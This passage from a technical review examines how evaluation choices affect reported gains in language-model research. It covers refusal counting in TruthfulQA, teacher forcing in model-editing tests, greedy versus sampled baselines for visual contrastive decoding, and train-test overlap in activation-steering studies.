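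| Model and method | Refused (%) | Both labels, all questions (%) | Both labels, answered questions (%) | Answered with both labels, as a share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unmodified | 43.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 33.7 |
| 8B, ITI | 25.5 | 66.1 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| 8B, DeCoRe-entropy | 38.7 | 53.0 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| 70B, unmodified | 53.1 | 66.5 | 74.4 | 34.9 |
| 70B, ITI | 37.9 | 56.9 | 70.8 | 43.9 |
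| 70B, DeCoRe-entropy | 56.8 | 49.1 | 71.7 | 31.0 |
| 70B, DeCoRe-entropy-lite | 52.0 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 35.3 |
| 70B, contrastive decoding | 52.3 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 35.0 |

On the 70B model, the headline scores range from 49.1% to 78.2%, and most of that spread comes from replies counted as refusals. Without them, the lite variant's gain of almost 12 points shrinks to less than half a point, and ITI's loss of 9.5 points becomes a gain of 9. This weakens the claim that ITI fails on the larger model, although the last column is a harsh measure because "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some questions.

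### Choosing from a list and writing an answer

A multiple-choice test cannot record a refusal unless refusal is one of the options, so it misses the behaviour that changes generation scores most. On the 70B model, DeCoRe-entropy raised MC1 from 49.6% to 54.0% while its headline generation score fell by 17 points. On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the generation score by 13.0 points but multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. With example questions in the prompt, ITI did not change multiple-choice accuracy.

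When a model generates an answer, a small change in its probabilities can change the first word and, with it, the rest of the answer. The same change may not affect how the model ranks the options in multiple choice, where every answer is fixed in advance.

Some methods need different code for generation and multiple choice. In generation, DoLa's plausibility constraint gives the tokens it discards a score of minus infinity. In multiple choice, a listed answer may contain such a token, which would make the answer's probability zero, so Chuang and colleagues use −1000 instead. This is still a very large penalty on a log scale. If one listed answer contains a discarded token and another does not, the penalty will outweigh any ordinary difference between them.

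The ranking of answers can also change with how an evaluator combines token probabilities into a score for the whole answer, even when the model's predictions are the same. Multiplying the probabilities favours short answers. Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.125, while eight tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give only 0.058. Taking the average per token (the geometric mean) gives 0.5 and 0.7, so the long answer scores higher.

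MC2 also depends on which answers are listed. Lin and colleagues included several versions of many correct answers. When the question is where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers include a named cemetery, the city of Glendale and "the U.S." Each added version can receive some probability and so raise MC2. The benchmark averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a model that assigned them all equal probability would score about 44%. LLaMA-7B's MC2 of 40% to 41% is therefore no better than that of a model with no preference among the answers, and a gain over it means something different from a gain over a baseline that already separates true from false.

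If the evaluator instead shows all the options and asks for a letter, the length of the answers no longer affects the calculation. The model can compare the options, but a bias toward a particular letter or position can influence the result.

### Weight editing and teacher forcing

Weight editing is the clearest case of a result that depends on the answer format, because researchers have scored the same edited models on the same questions in two ways and got very different results. The usual test relies on teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step. Let x be the question, y* the correct answer and ŷ the model's output. The two ways of producing token j are

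teacher forcing: ŷ_j = argmax p(y | x, y*_1, …, y*_{j−1})

free generation: ŷ_j = argmax p(y | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_{j−1})

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing needs only one pass through the model, with the question and the correct answer joined as input. No prediction depends on an earlier one, so a mistake cannot spread. Likelihood scoring in TruthfulQA works similarly, since the model scores each listed answer rather than generating its own.

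Teacher forcing can give an edited model partial credit for an answer it would not generate freely. For example, an edit might be intended to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" If each name is one token and the edited model predicts "Walter" first, the evaluator marks that token wrong, replaces it with "Horacio" and asks for the next token. The model then predicts "Coppola" and scores 50%. In free generation, it would continue from "Walter", probably with some other surname, and score zero.

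Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured this effect and three others. The question about Grete Stern comes from their benchmark, QAEdit, which has 19,249 entries drawn from three established question-answering datasets. They tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. The conventional evaluation gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic evaluation adds task instructions, lets the model write until it reaches a stop signal and has a judge model mark the whole answer.

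Under the realistic evaluation, the six methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the QAEdit questions that Llama-2-7b-chat originally answered incorrectly, compared with about 96% in conventional evaluations. Across all three models, the QAEdit average fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. Averages on the older benchmarks also fell sharply, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions cannot be the main cause of the drop.

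The format also changed the ranking. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the editing method WISE scored 99.8% in the conventional evaluation, ahead of an older method, ROME, at 95.5%. In the realistic evaluation, ROME scored 58.5% and WISE 21.6%. The score of a third method, GRACE, dropped from 98.3% to 1.2%.

Yang and colleagues changed one element at a time to separate the causes, testing five methods on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Averaging their results over the five methods gives these success rates.

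| Scoring | Bare question (%) | With task instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, correct length, token match | 97.1 | 80.5 |
| Free generation, correct length, token match | 93.1 | 61.3 |
| Free generation, correct length, judge model | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| Free generation, natural stop, judge model | 29.8 | 34.4 |

Dropping teacher forcing lowers the score by 4 points with the bare question and by 19 points with instructions. The drop is small when the test prompt is identical to the one used for the edit, because the model then usually starts correctly and few errors carry over into later tokens. Letting the model generate until it stops on its own lowers the score by 61 points with the bare question and by 20 with instructions, a larger drop in both cases. The two changes are related because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer.

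Models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Such a model may have learned the new fact and only failed to stop, so the 38.5% is not a pure measure of factual recall. But the whole answer still matters, because a user would see all of it, and neither the correct tokens nor the correct length is available outside a test.

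The criticism has had some effect on later work. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core metric and cites Yang and colleagues for the change. It notes that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but degrade substantially in free generation after aggressive changes to the weights. An editing score from 2023 or 2024 is therefore a poor baseline for a newer paper unless the two evaluations used the same format.

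### Prompts used to build a steering vector

Researchers who use steering methods also need prompts to record the activations from which they compute the direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of these prompts matters. The study used contrastive activation addition, a steering method whose vector is the difference between the average activations for answers with and without a behaviour. It tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with a different target behaviour for each dataset.

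The seven prompt types used different combinations of three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. One type used only the filled-in answer, and another used all three elements. For each type and dataset, the team built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The test prompt was always the same, so only the vector changed.

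All seven prompt types helped on average, and none was clearly best. The measure was the change in the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers. This gap can shift toward the desired answer without changing which answer the model would choose. Even by this lenient measure, steering made the desired answer less likely on 29% to 43% of all questions, depending on the prompt type. Within single datasets the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and on the six hardest datasets some prompt types had a negative average effect.

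The vectors differed much more than their average results. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built from the same questions with different prompts. Braun and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low values is that processing a given answer requires different computations from producing one. They record activations at the answer when the prompt includes it, and otherwise when the model is about to produce it.

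Results for the different prompt types also rose and fell together across datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account of the work, attributes the unreliability to behaviours that no single direction represents well. If that is right, using a better prompt to build the vector will not fix poor steering on those behaviours. The evidence comes from one model, one steering method and two-option questions. The test prompt also never changed, so the results do not show how well any of the seven vectors would work under a different one.

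## Sampled and greedy baselines in vision-language models

Two teams can report different baselines for the same model, questions and prompt if one samples the model's answers and the other decodes them greedily. In vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them, this choice accounts for a large part of the gains reported for contrastive decoding.

### How visual contrastive decoding works

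Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. The method is based on the idea that a model relies more on patterns learned from text and common scenes when the image is unclear. In their example, adding noise to a picture of a black banana makes "black" less probable and the usual banana colours more probable. A noisy image should therefore bring out the model's hallucinations, and subtracting the predictions made from that image should remove them.

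The model runs twice for each new token. The normal run gets the original image, the prompt and the text written so far, and gives every candidate token a raw score, or logit. The second run gets the same text with a noisy copy of the image. VCD combines the two logits of each token w:

score(w) = (1 + a) · normal logit(w) − a · noisy logit(w)

The usual plausibility constraint then removes tokens whose normal probability is below a fraction b of the top token's. The decoder turns the remaining scores into probabilities and samples from them. Leng and colleagues use a = 1 and b = 0.1.

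The score equals the normal logit plus a times the drop from the normal to the noisy logit. The contrast therefore favours "black" over "yellow" only if noise lowers the logit of "black" more. Under greedy decoding, this advantage must also make up for any lead "yellow" had in the normal run. Shin (2026) derives in *BTS* that the top token loses its place exactly when, for some surviving rival, a times the rival's advantage from the contrast exceeds the log of the ratio of the top token's normal probability to the rival's. With b = 0.1, every surviving rival has at least a tenth of the top token's normal probability, so the lead to overcome is at most log 10, about 2.3.

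### What the constraint does on its own

Suppose a picture shows a cup but no bowl, fork or vase, and the model is about to name an object. The table gives made-up probabilities for the two runs and the resulting chance of sampling each token, with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| Token | Normal run | Noisy run | Constraint alone | Contrast alone | Both (VCD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
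| bowl | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| fork | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| vase | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The cutoff is 0.085, so the constraint leaves only "cup". Plain sampling names an absent object 15% of the time, while greedy decoding, VCD, and sampling with the constraint alone never do. VCD therefore improves on plain sampling by 15 percentage points, but does not improve on greedy decoding or on the constraint alone.

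The constraint has less effect when the model is unsure. With normal probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, the cutoff is 0.04 and all four tokens remain. On a question with only two possible answers, constrained sampling is identical to greedy decoding when the leading answer has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%.

The contrast can sharpen sampling even without the constraint. If noise made all tokens equally likely, the formula with a = 1 would double the normal logits, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The greedy choice would not change.

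Greedy decoding has an advantage over sampling on yes-or-no tests like POPE. On questions where the model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and that answer is right 80% of the time, greedy decoding scores 80%, while sampling scores 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares greedy decoding with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable tokens. Greedy decoding had higher POPE accuracy on all four models, with an especially large gap of about 16 points on MiniGPT-4.

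### The baseline in the original paper

Leng and colleagues use plain sampling as the baseline in their main results. On POPE questions about randomly chosen absent objects, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.29% to 87.73%. An appendix repeats the test with other ways of choosing tokens.

| Decoding | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 1.5 | 79.28 | 86.97 | +7.69 |
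| Top 50 tokens | 83.04 | 87.49 | +4.45 |
| Nucleus sampling, 90% of probability | 84.91 | 87.82 | +2.91 |
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 85.17 | 87.94 | +2.77 |
| Greedy | 87.10 | 88.49 | +1.39 |

As Leng and colleagues point out, VCD beats the baseline in every row. But its score varies by only 1.5 points across the rows, while the baseline's varies by almost 8, so the size of the gain depends mostly on the baseline.

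VCD's remaining gain under greedy decoding comes with more "Yes" answers. The published precision and recall imply that VCD correctly answers about 124 more of the 1,500 questions about objects in the picture. They also imply that it wrongly answers "Yes" to about 114 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects, up from about 31 without VCD.

In the appendix, Leng and colleagues also vary b on MME, a broader benchmark of perception and reasoning. VCD's perception score is 1299 without the constraint, 1341 with b = 0.1, and 1474 with b = 0.5. They take this as evidence that the constraint is important for reducing hallucination. Another possible explanation is that a stricter constraint brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, which scored 1475 in a later study.

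### Yes-or-no questions

That study, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), tested VCD and two related methods on POPE. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), adds a misleading instruction to the second run instead of noise to the image. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that receive little attention in the model's early layers.

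Yin and colleagues also built two methods that do not target hallucination. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table shows accuracy under greedy decoding for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with the share of "Yes" answers in brackets. COCO and GQA are image collections. Adversarial questions ask about objects that are absent from the picture but often appear alongside the objects in it.

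| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 87.1 (39.2) | 83.6 (42.6) | 80.9 (53.9) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 81.9 (53.1) | 78.0 (63.3) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 82.3 (47.9) | 79.9 (57.8) |
| Request to answer "Yes" | 87.6 (40.2) | 83.7 (44.0) | 80.5 (55.9) |
| "Yes" when close | 89.6 (44.2) | 83.6 (50.1) | 76.4 (65.9) |

The correct answer to half of the questions is "Yes". On the random COCO questions, the unmodified model says "Yes" too rarely, so any change that makes it say "Yes" more often helps. On the adversarial GQA questions, it already says "Yes" too often, and all four methods lower its accuracy.

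VCD pushes answers towards "Yes" because the noisy run it subtracts favours "No". With only the noisy image, the model answered "Yes" to 28.2% of the random COCO questions, compared with 39.2% for the original image. Yin and colleagues suggest that noise hides objects, so the model reports that they are absent. VCD assumes nearly the opposite, that noise makes the model report objects that are not there.

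Yin and colleagues tested the constraint under sampling by removing the contrast and keeping the rest. On random GQA questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 83.8% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the constraint alone and 86.6% with VCD. On adversarial questions, the scores were 75.1%, 76.3% and 76.4%. They state in the text that the constraint adds about 2.5%, but their GQA results show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models, or 52% to 93% of VCD's gain in the same setting.

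The constraint accounts for a smaller share of VCD's gain over sampling on the random COCO questions, 1.8 of 4.2 points. Sampling scores 83.6%, the constraint alone 85.4%, greedy decoding 87.1% and VCD 87.8%. The push towards "Yes" probably accounts for much of the rest of the gain, since this is the set where the model answers "Yes" too rarely.

An irrelevant method can match VCD, so POPE accuracy is poor evidence for VCD, but the contrast may still carry information about the image. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on 9,000 COCO questions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. For each question, they measured how far the contrast shifts the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. They then replaced these shifts with their average, so that every question got the same shift.

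Averaging VCD's shifts raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48%, although it should have lowered accuracy if the shifts were well matched to the images. SID also improved, from 85.89% to 86.43%, while ICD lost 0.11 points. Greedy decoding scored about 85.5%, and the best single constant reached almost 86.9%. The averages needed no tuning for accuracy. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant using the test questions, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting.

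VCD pushed the answer further towards "Yes" in 96.5% of the 257 cases where the unmodified model reported an absent object. SID distinguishes somewhat better between correct and false "Yes" answers, giving the correct one the larger push in 69% of pairs, compared with 52% for VCD. But on average it still pushes false answers towards "Yes".

### Captions

Bendre and colleagues also tested captions, using 500 COCO images, three models and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table gives CHAIR_s, the percentage of captions that contain a hallucination (lower is better). VCD and SID use sampling with b = 0.1.

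| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding does best on all three models. VCD includes the constraint but scores 3.8 to 5.3 points worse than the constraint alone, so adding the contrast seems to do harm in this test. Yin and colleagues also found that VCD did worse than the baseline when both used greedy decoding, with CHAIR_s rising from 21.6 to 25.4.

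At the default setting, constrained sampling still differs from greedy decoding, at least for long answers. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between LLaVA's sampled and greedy answers, where 1 means the same set of tokens. The overlap was 0.34 with no constraint, 0.41 at b = 0.1 and 0.97 at b = 1. On LLaVA-Bench, where a judge model scores open-ended answers, LLaVA scored 56.1 with unconstrained sampling, 56.7 with the constraint and 62.1 with greedy decoding. In captioning, the constraint recovered almost all of greedy decoding's advantage over sampling on Qwen and InternVL, but only about half of it on LLaVA.

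In another control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the constraint. They tested only LLaVA and averaged three runs. The random version of VCD scored 51.4, well below VCD's 57.2, and the random version of SID scored 51.5, against 51.8 for SID. Small random changes to the logits should behave much like the constraint alone, which scored 53.4. The two-point difference is probably chance, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real effect.

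They also checked whether the contrast lowers the logits of hallucinated objects. In LLaVA's captions, VCD had raised the logits of 66.5% of the hallucinated object words and 61.1% of the real ones. This evidence is weakened because words that reach the caption are more likely to be ones the contrast raised, and because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, VCD raised 49.7% of the hallucinated objects and 53.3% of the real ones, so it barely distinguished between them. SID showed the intended pattern on LLaVA, raising 38.8% of hallucinated candidates and 58.7% of real ones.

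An earlier result also suggests that SID depends less on the constraint than VCD and ICD do. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), which introduced SID, gives caption scores for LLaVA-1.5 with and without the constraint. Sampling had a CHAIR_s of 51.3. VCD scored 48.0 with the constraint and 51.9 without it, so it lost its whole gain, as did ICD. SID scored 45.0 with the constraint and 46.5 without it, keeping most of its gain. However, all of these runs used sampling, and in the later test by Bendre and colleagues, SID improved on sampling but did not beat greedy decoding.

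### Contrasts that beat greedy decoding

The VCD team does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. In its own greedy comparison, VCD gained 1.39 points, and Yin and colleagues found a similar gain on the same type of question. On LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the gain was 2.5 points. VCD can therefore beat a greedy baseline on POPE, but mainly where the model answers "Yes" too rarely.

Shin found a more consistent gain by removing the image from the second run instead of adding noise to it. On adversarial POPE questions, removing the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.58% with greedy decoding to 84.50%, while adding noise lowered it to 80.71%. Across three models and three question sets, contrast with no image never scored below greedy decoding and was significantly better in four of the nine cases after correction for multiple tests. These gains are small and do not necessarily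 show better use of the image, since a single constant added 1.4 points in the test by Bendre and colleagues. In captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, neither contrast reduced hallucination, and contrast with no image significantly increased the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture.

There is little evidence that VCD improves scores outside hallucination tests. *HalluRNN* (2025) uses greedy decoding for every method on MM-Vet, a benchmark of mixed visual skills. LLaVA-1.5 scores 31.1 overall both with and without VCD, although with VCD its score on spatial questions rises from 25.1 to 28.4 and its score on mathematics falls from 11.5 to 3.8.

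In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the contrast before any filtering. They showed models 2,000 COCO images, each with one correct object and four absent ones as options, and checked whether the contrast favoured the correct object over the average absent one. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did for 41.6% of the images with VCD, 74.7% with SID, 93.6% with ICD and 98.3% with AvisC, whose second run keeps only the parts of the image that attract unusually high attention. Accuracy under sampling rose from 71.1% to 83.1% with AvisC and fell to 69.2% with VCD.

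Sharpening might explain the 98.3%, but the constraint can't. If the second run had no preference among the options, the contrast would only sharpen the normal run's preferences, which are usually right. This would raise sampled accuracy without changing any greedy answer.

The POPE results in *CONCOR* leave the same doubt. With sampling, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and cut false alarms from 8.1% to 7.0%. Because both rates improved, Chen and colleagues conclude that AvisC genuinely suppresses hallucination. But plain greedy decoding did better on both, with rates of 76.7% and 5.7%, calculated from counts that Bendre and colleagues report for what should be the same 9,000 questions. This comparison is risky because the figures come from two papers, and a greedy run of AvisC would settle the matter.

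Newer papers still differ in their choice of baseline. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) samples its answers on POPE, while *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses greedy decoding for reproducibility. It is safest to report both, as *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. On the hallucination part of MME, its method gained 55.0 points over the greedy baseline and 17.2 over the nucleus sampling baseline. The nucleus baseline scored slightly higher than the greedy one (612.2 to 605.0), so greedy decoding is not always the harder baseline to beat.

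### Caption length and the choice of images

Bendre and colleagues report a greedy CHAIR_s of 50.0 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, while Yin and colleagues report 21.6 for greedy decoding. Caption length is the most likely reason for the difference, since longer captions tend to score worse. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports greedy scores of 21.3, 46.9 and 47.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B under three length limits.

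*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) measured the effect on one set of 400 images. The paper's method combines a small trained add-on with a penalty on naming objects when selected attention heads put little weight on the image.

| Token limit | Greedy baseline | VCD | Their method | Gain of their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
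| 64 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 21.5 | −6.5 |
| 80 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 23.0 | −13.5 |
| 128 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 21.5 | −29.8 |

The improvement more than quadruples between the lowest and highest limits, although the method's score is the same at both. The method produces shorter captions (an average of 44 words at the highest limit, compared with 84 for the baseline), so a higher limit mainly gives the baseline more room for mistakes. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports CHAIR at 64 and 512 tokens for this reason, and notes that asking for a description "in detail" or "in brief" also affects the score.

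Equal length does not make captions fully comparable. Chen and colleagues (*CONCOR*) had LLaVA continue captions for 120 images after either neutral text or text full of colours and adjectives. Neither text introduced new objects, and they cut the continuations for each image to the same length. CHAIR_s was 20.0 after the neutral text and 31.7 after the descriptive text. The descriptive text also led the model to mention more objects (195, up from 135), but the share of mentions that were wrong barely changed (23.7% and 24.1%).

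The choice of images adds further uncertainty, which Sandhu and colleagues estimated by repeatedly resampling their 400 images with replacement. The 95% interval for the greedy baseline runs from 23.8 to 32.3 at 64 tokens and from 46.5 to 56.0 at 128. A baseline copied from a study that used a different sample of 400 images could therefore easily be several points off, even with the same model, prompt and length limit.

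## Training splits, test overlap and dataset versions

TruthfulQA has no training or development split. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions as a test "intended only for the zero-shot setting", in which a model sees none of them before it answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, gives this as the reason for the missing splits. But ITI and many of its successors need labelled true and false answers to find their directions, and they take them from TruthfulQA, so each team has to divide the questions itself.

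### How ITI divides the questions

Li and colleagues use two-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the questions into two halves of about 408.
2. Divide the first half again, 4:1. Train the probes on the larger part (about 326 questions), using each question's true and false reference answers.
3. Rank the attention heads by how accurate their probes are on the smaller part (about 82 questions), and keep the best.
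4. Steer those heads while the model answers the second half, and score the answers.
5. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two scores.

Every question is scored once, by a model whose directions came from the other half.

Li and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the steering strength outside this loop, on 81 questions that they do not mention excluding from the final scoring. If they kept these questions in, about a tenth of the scored questions were also used to choose the settings. Any bias is probably small, because two settings cannot store the answers to 81 questions, but it would favour ITI over an untuned baseline.

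### The dispute over zero-shot comparison

Andy Zou, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering, said his team left ITI out of its comparison because ITI trains and validates on TruthfulQA questions, while his team claims only that its unsupervised method beats the zero-shot baseline. He added that the team had tried a released LLaMA-2 model with ITI built in, and it scored lower than their method.

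The case for ITI is that held-out folds are normal practice in supervised learning and that its directions can memorise little about the answers. ITI scored 43.5% on LLaMA-7B when trained on 5% of the questions and 42.3% when trained on half of them. If it worked by storing answers to similar questions, training on more questions should have raised the score.

*Adaptive Activation Steering* compares ITI and representation engineering using the same training questions for both. On LLaMA-7B with two folds, ITI scored 29.9% on True\*Info and 28.7% on MC1, while representation engineering scored 25.4% and 27.4%. This suggests that ITI's lead, where it has one, does not come only from access to the benchmark. The comparison doesn't address Zou's objection, which is about what an unsupervised method should be compared with.

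A method that uses labelled questions should be compared with a baseline that also uses them, and the obvious choice is a prompt that includes them. Li and colleagues found that such a prompt helped LLaMA-7B more than ITI did. Two later papers tested the same baseline, using about 5% of the questions for training. The table gives True\*Info scores, with each paper's own method in the third row.

| LLaMA-7B, few-shot setting | *Truth Forest* | *Adaptive Activation Steering* |
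|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| ITI | 40.2 | 28.6 |
| The paper's own method | 41.5 | 39.1 |
| Example questions in the prompt | 45.9 | 39.5 |
| Examples and ITI | 48.2 | 39.4 |
| Examples and the paper's own method | 57.5 | 46.6 |

Neither new method on its own beats the examples alone. The two methods add 11.6 and 7.1 points when combined with the examples, whereas ITI adds 2.3 points in one paper and nothing in the other. A gain over the zero-shot baseline therefore reflects both the labelled questions and the steering. The last two rows come closer to isolating the effect of steering.

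### Splits in later papers

*Truth Forest* and *Adaptive Activation Steering* follow ITI in splitting the TruthfulQA questions into two folds. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which trains a small network to produce a separate steering vector for each question, uses a single split. *DISCO* (2025), another steering method, uses separate training, validation and test questions from a revised version of the benchmark. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses TruthfulQA only as a test on unfamiliar data. *DeCoRe* (Gema and colleagues) uses released models with ITI already built in.

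| Work | Questions used for learning | Questions scored |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | one half, divided 4:1 | the other half, then swapped |
| *Truth Forest* | one half | the other half, then swapped; average of four runs |
| *Adaptive Activation Steering* | 408 | the rest, then swapped |
| *TruthFlow* | 408 | 409, once |
| ITI as rerun in *DeCoRe* | TruthfulQA questions, none held out for the test | all 817 |
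| *DISCO* | 376, and 171 for validation | 243, once |
| *Diagnosing Correctness Probes* | none | all 790 of the revised version |

The first three rows have comparable splits, but their judges are still an obstacle to comparing them. The scores in *TruthFlow* cover only half the benchmark and depend on which half was used. If a model has an MC1 of about 34% on all 817 questions, its score on a random half would be within about 3.2 points of that 95% of the time. *TruthFlow* reports 32.0% for the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the two papers that scored every question report 33.7% and 33.8%. Chance could easily produce this difference, but the 32.0% is still not a suitable baseline for a new method scored on all 817 questions.

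The ITI scores in *DeCoRe* have a more serious problem, because some of the test questions must also have been used to learn ITI's directions. Gema and colleagues scored released ITI models on the full TruthfulQA benchmark. Each released model has one fixed set of directions, so they could not switch to directions learned from a different fold. They note that ITI trains on TruthfulQA data, while the other methods in their comparison need no training. The model card for an earlier release, *honest llama2 chat 7B* by likenneth, also describes the built-in intervention as "learned from TruthfulQA".

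*TruthFlow* provides a rough check, because it tests ITI on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with held-out questions.

| ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Generation | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthFlow*, held-out half | 48.0 → 49.3 (+1.4) | 32.8 → 35.5 (+2.7) | 50.8 → 54.0 (+3.2) |
| *DeCoRe*, released model | 44.6 → 66.1 (+21.6) | 39.4 → 43.7 (+4.3) | 55.7 → 62.8 (+7.1) |

The two generation gains come from different judges and prompts, and ITI cut refusals sharply in *DeCoRe*, so comparing them provides little evidence about overlap. The multiple-choice scores need no judge, and they also show a larger gain where the training questions were part of the test. Overlap would produce this pattern, but so might the prompts, which also differ for multiple choice, or the released model's shifting of activations in the prompt as well as the answer. Scoring the released model separately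 on questions that were and were not used to learn its directions would show whether overlap explains the larger gain, if the list of those questions is still available.

In *TruthFlow*, ITI lowered True\*Info on held-out questions for four of the six models, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The large gains reported for ITI in 2023 do not seem to carry over to newer chat models when the test questions are new.

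### Transfer to other datasets

Testing directions from TruthfulQA on a different dataset removes direct overlap. Li and colleagues did this with Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two large sets of factual questions, and with MMLU, a test of academic subjects. They made the first two multiple-choice by having GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question. ITI slightly improved the scores. In similar tests, adaptive steering gained 1.9 points on each of Natural Questions and MMLU.

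When the model has to write the answer, ITI does much worse. In *TruthFlow*, ITI lowered the True\*Info of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50.4% to 38.1% on Natural Questions, from 55.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA, and from 33.9% to 16.1% on HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. Gema and colleagues found similar losses with the released model, whose score fell from 56.6% to 48.4% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 15.6% on PopQA, a test of obscure facts. On the 70B model, the losses were between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

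The early transfer tests used LLaMA-7B, so the change of model may explain part of the reversal. The answer format probably explains some of it too, since a shift that helps a model choose between two given answers does not necessarily help it recall an answer.

TruthFlow's transfer results are better than ITI's, but *TruthFlow* is generous in calling them significant improvements. With this model, the method gains 13.2 points in True\*Info on TruthfulQA, and 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 points on the three other datasets. It does no harm there, but most of what it learned seems to be specific to TruthfulQA.

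### Several tests with one name

The questions have also changed. In January 2025, Owain Evans, James Chua and Steph Lin released a binary version of TruthfulQA, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, and recommended it over the original multiple-choice version. The model must pick the correct answer from two options. They chose each incorrect answer by hand to express the misconception that the question targets, and kept it close to the correct one in format and length where possible.

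The revised file has 790 questions in 37 categories, where the original had 817 in 38. Accounts of the missing 27 differ. *DISCO* attributes the change to the removal of outdated questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, explain that these questions have no designated best incorrect answer, so they cannot form a pair. Both may be true, since nobody had a reason to write new answers for questions that were on their way out. (*DISCO* gives the total as 791, but its three splits add up to 790.)

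Both versions remain in use. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a tutorial for a steering toolkit, loads the 817-question copy from Hugging Face. Even papers that use all 817 questions may use different reference answers. Li and colleagues report 5,918 question-answer pairs, and *Adaptive Activation Steering* reports 5,882. A difference of 36 pairs is unlikely to change a steering direction much, but MC2 depends directly on which answers are listed.
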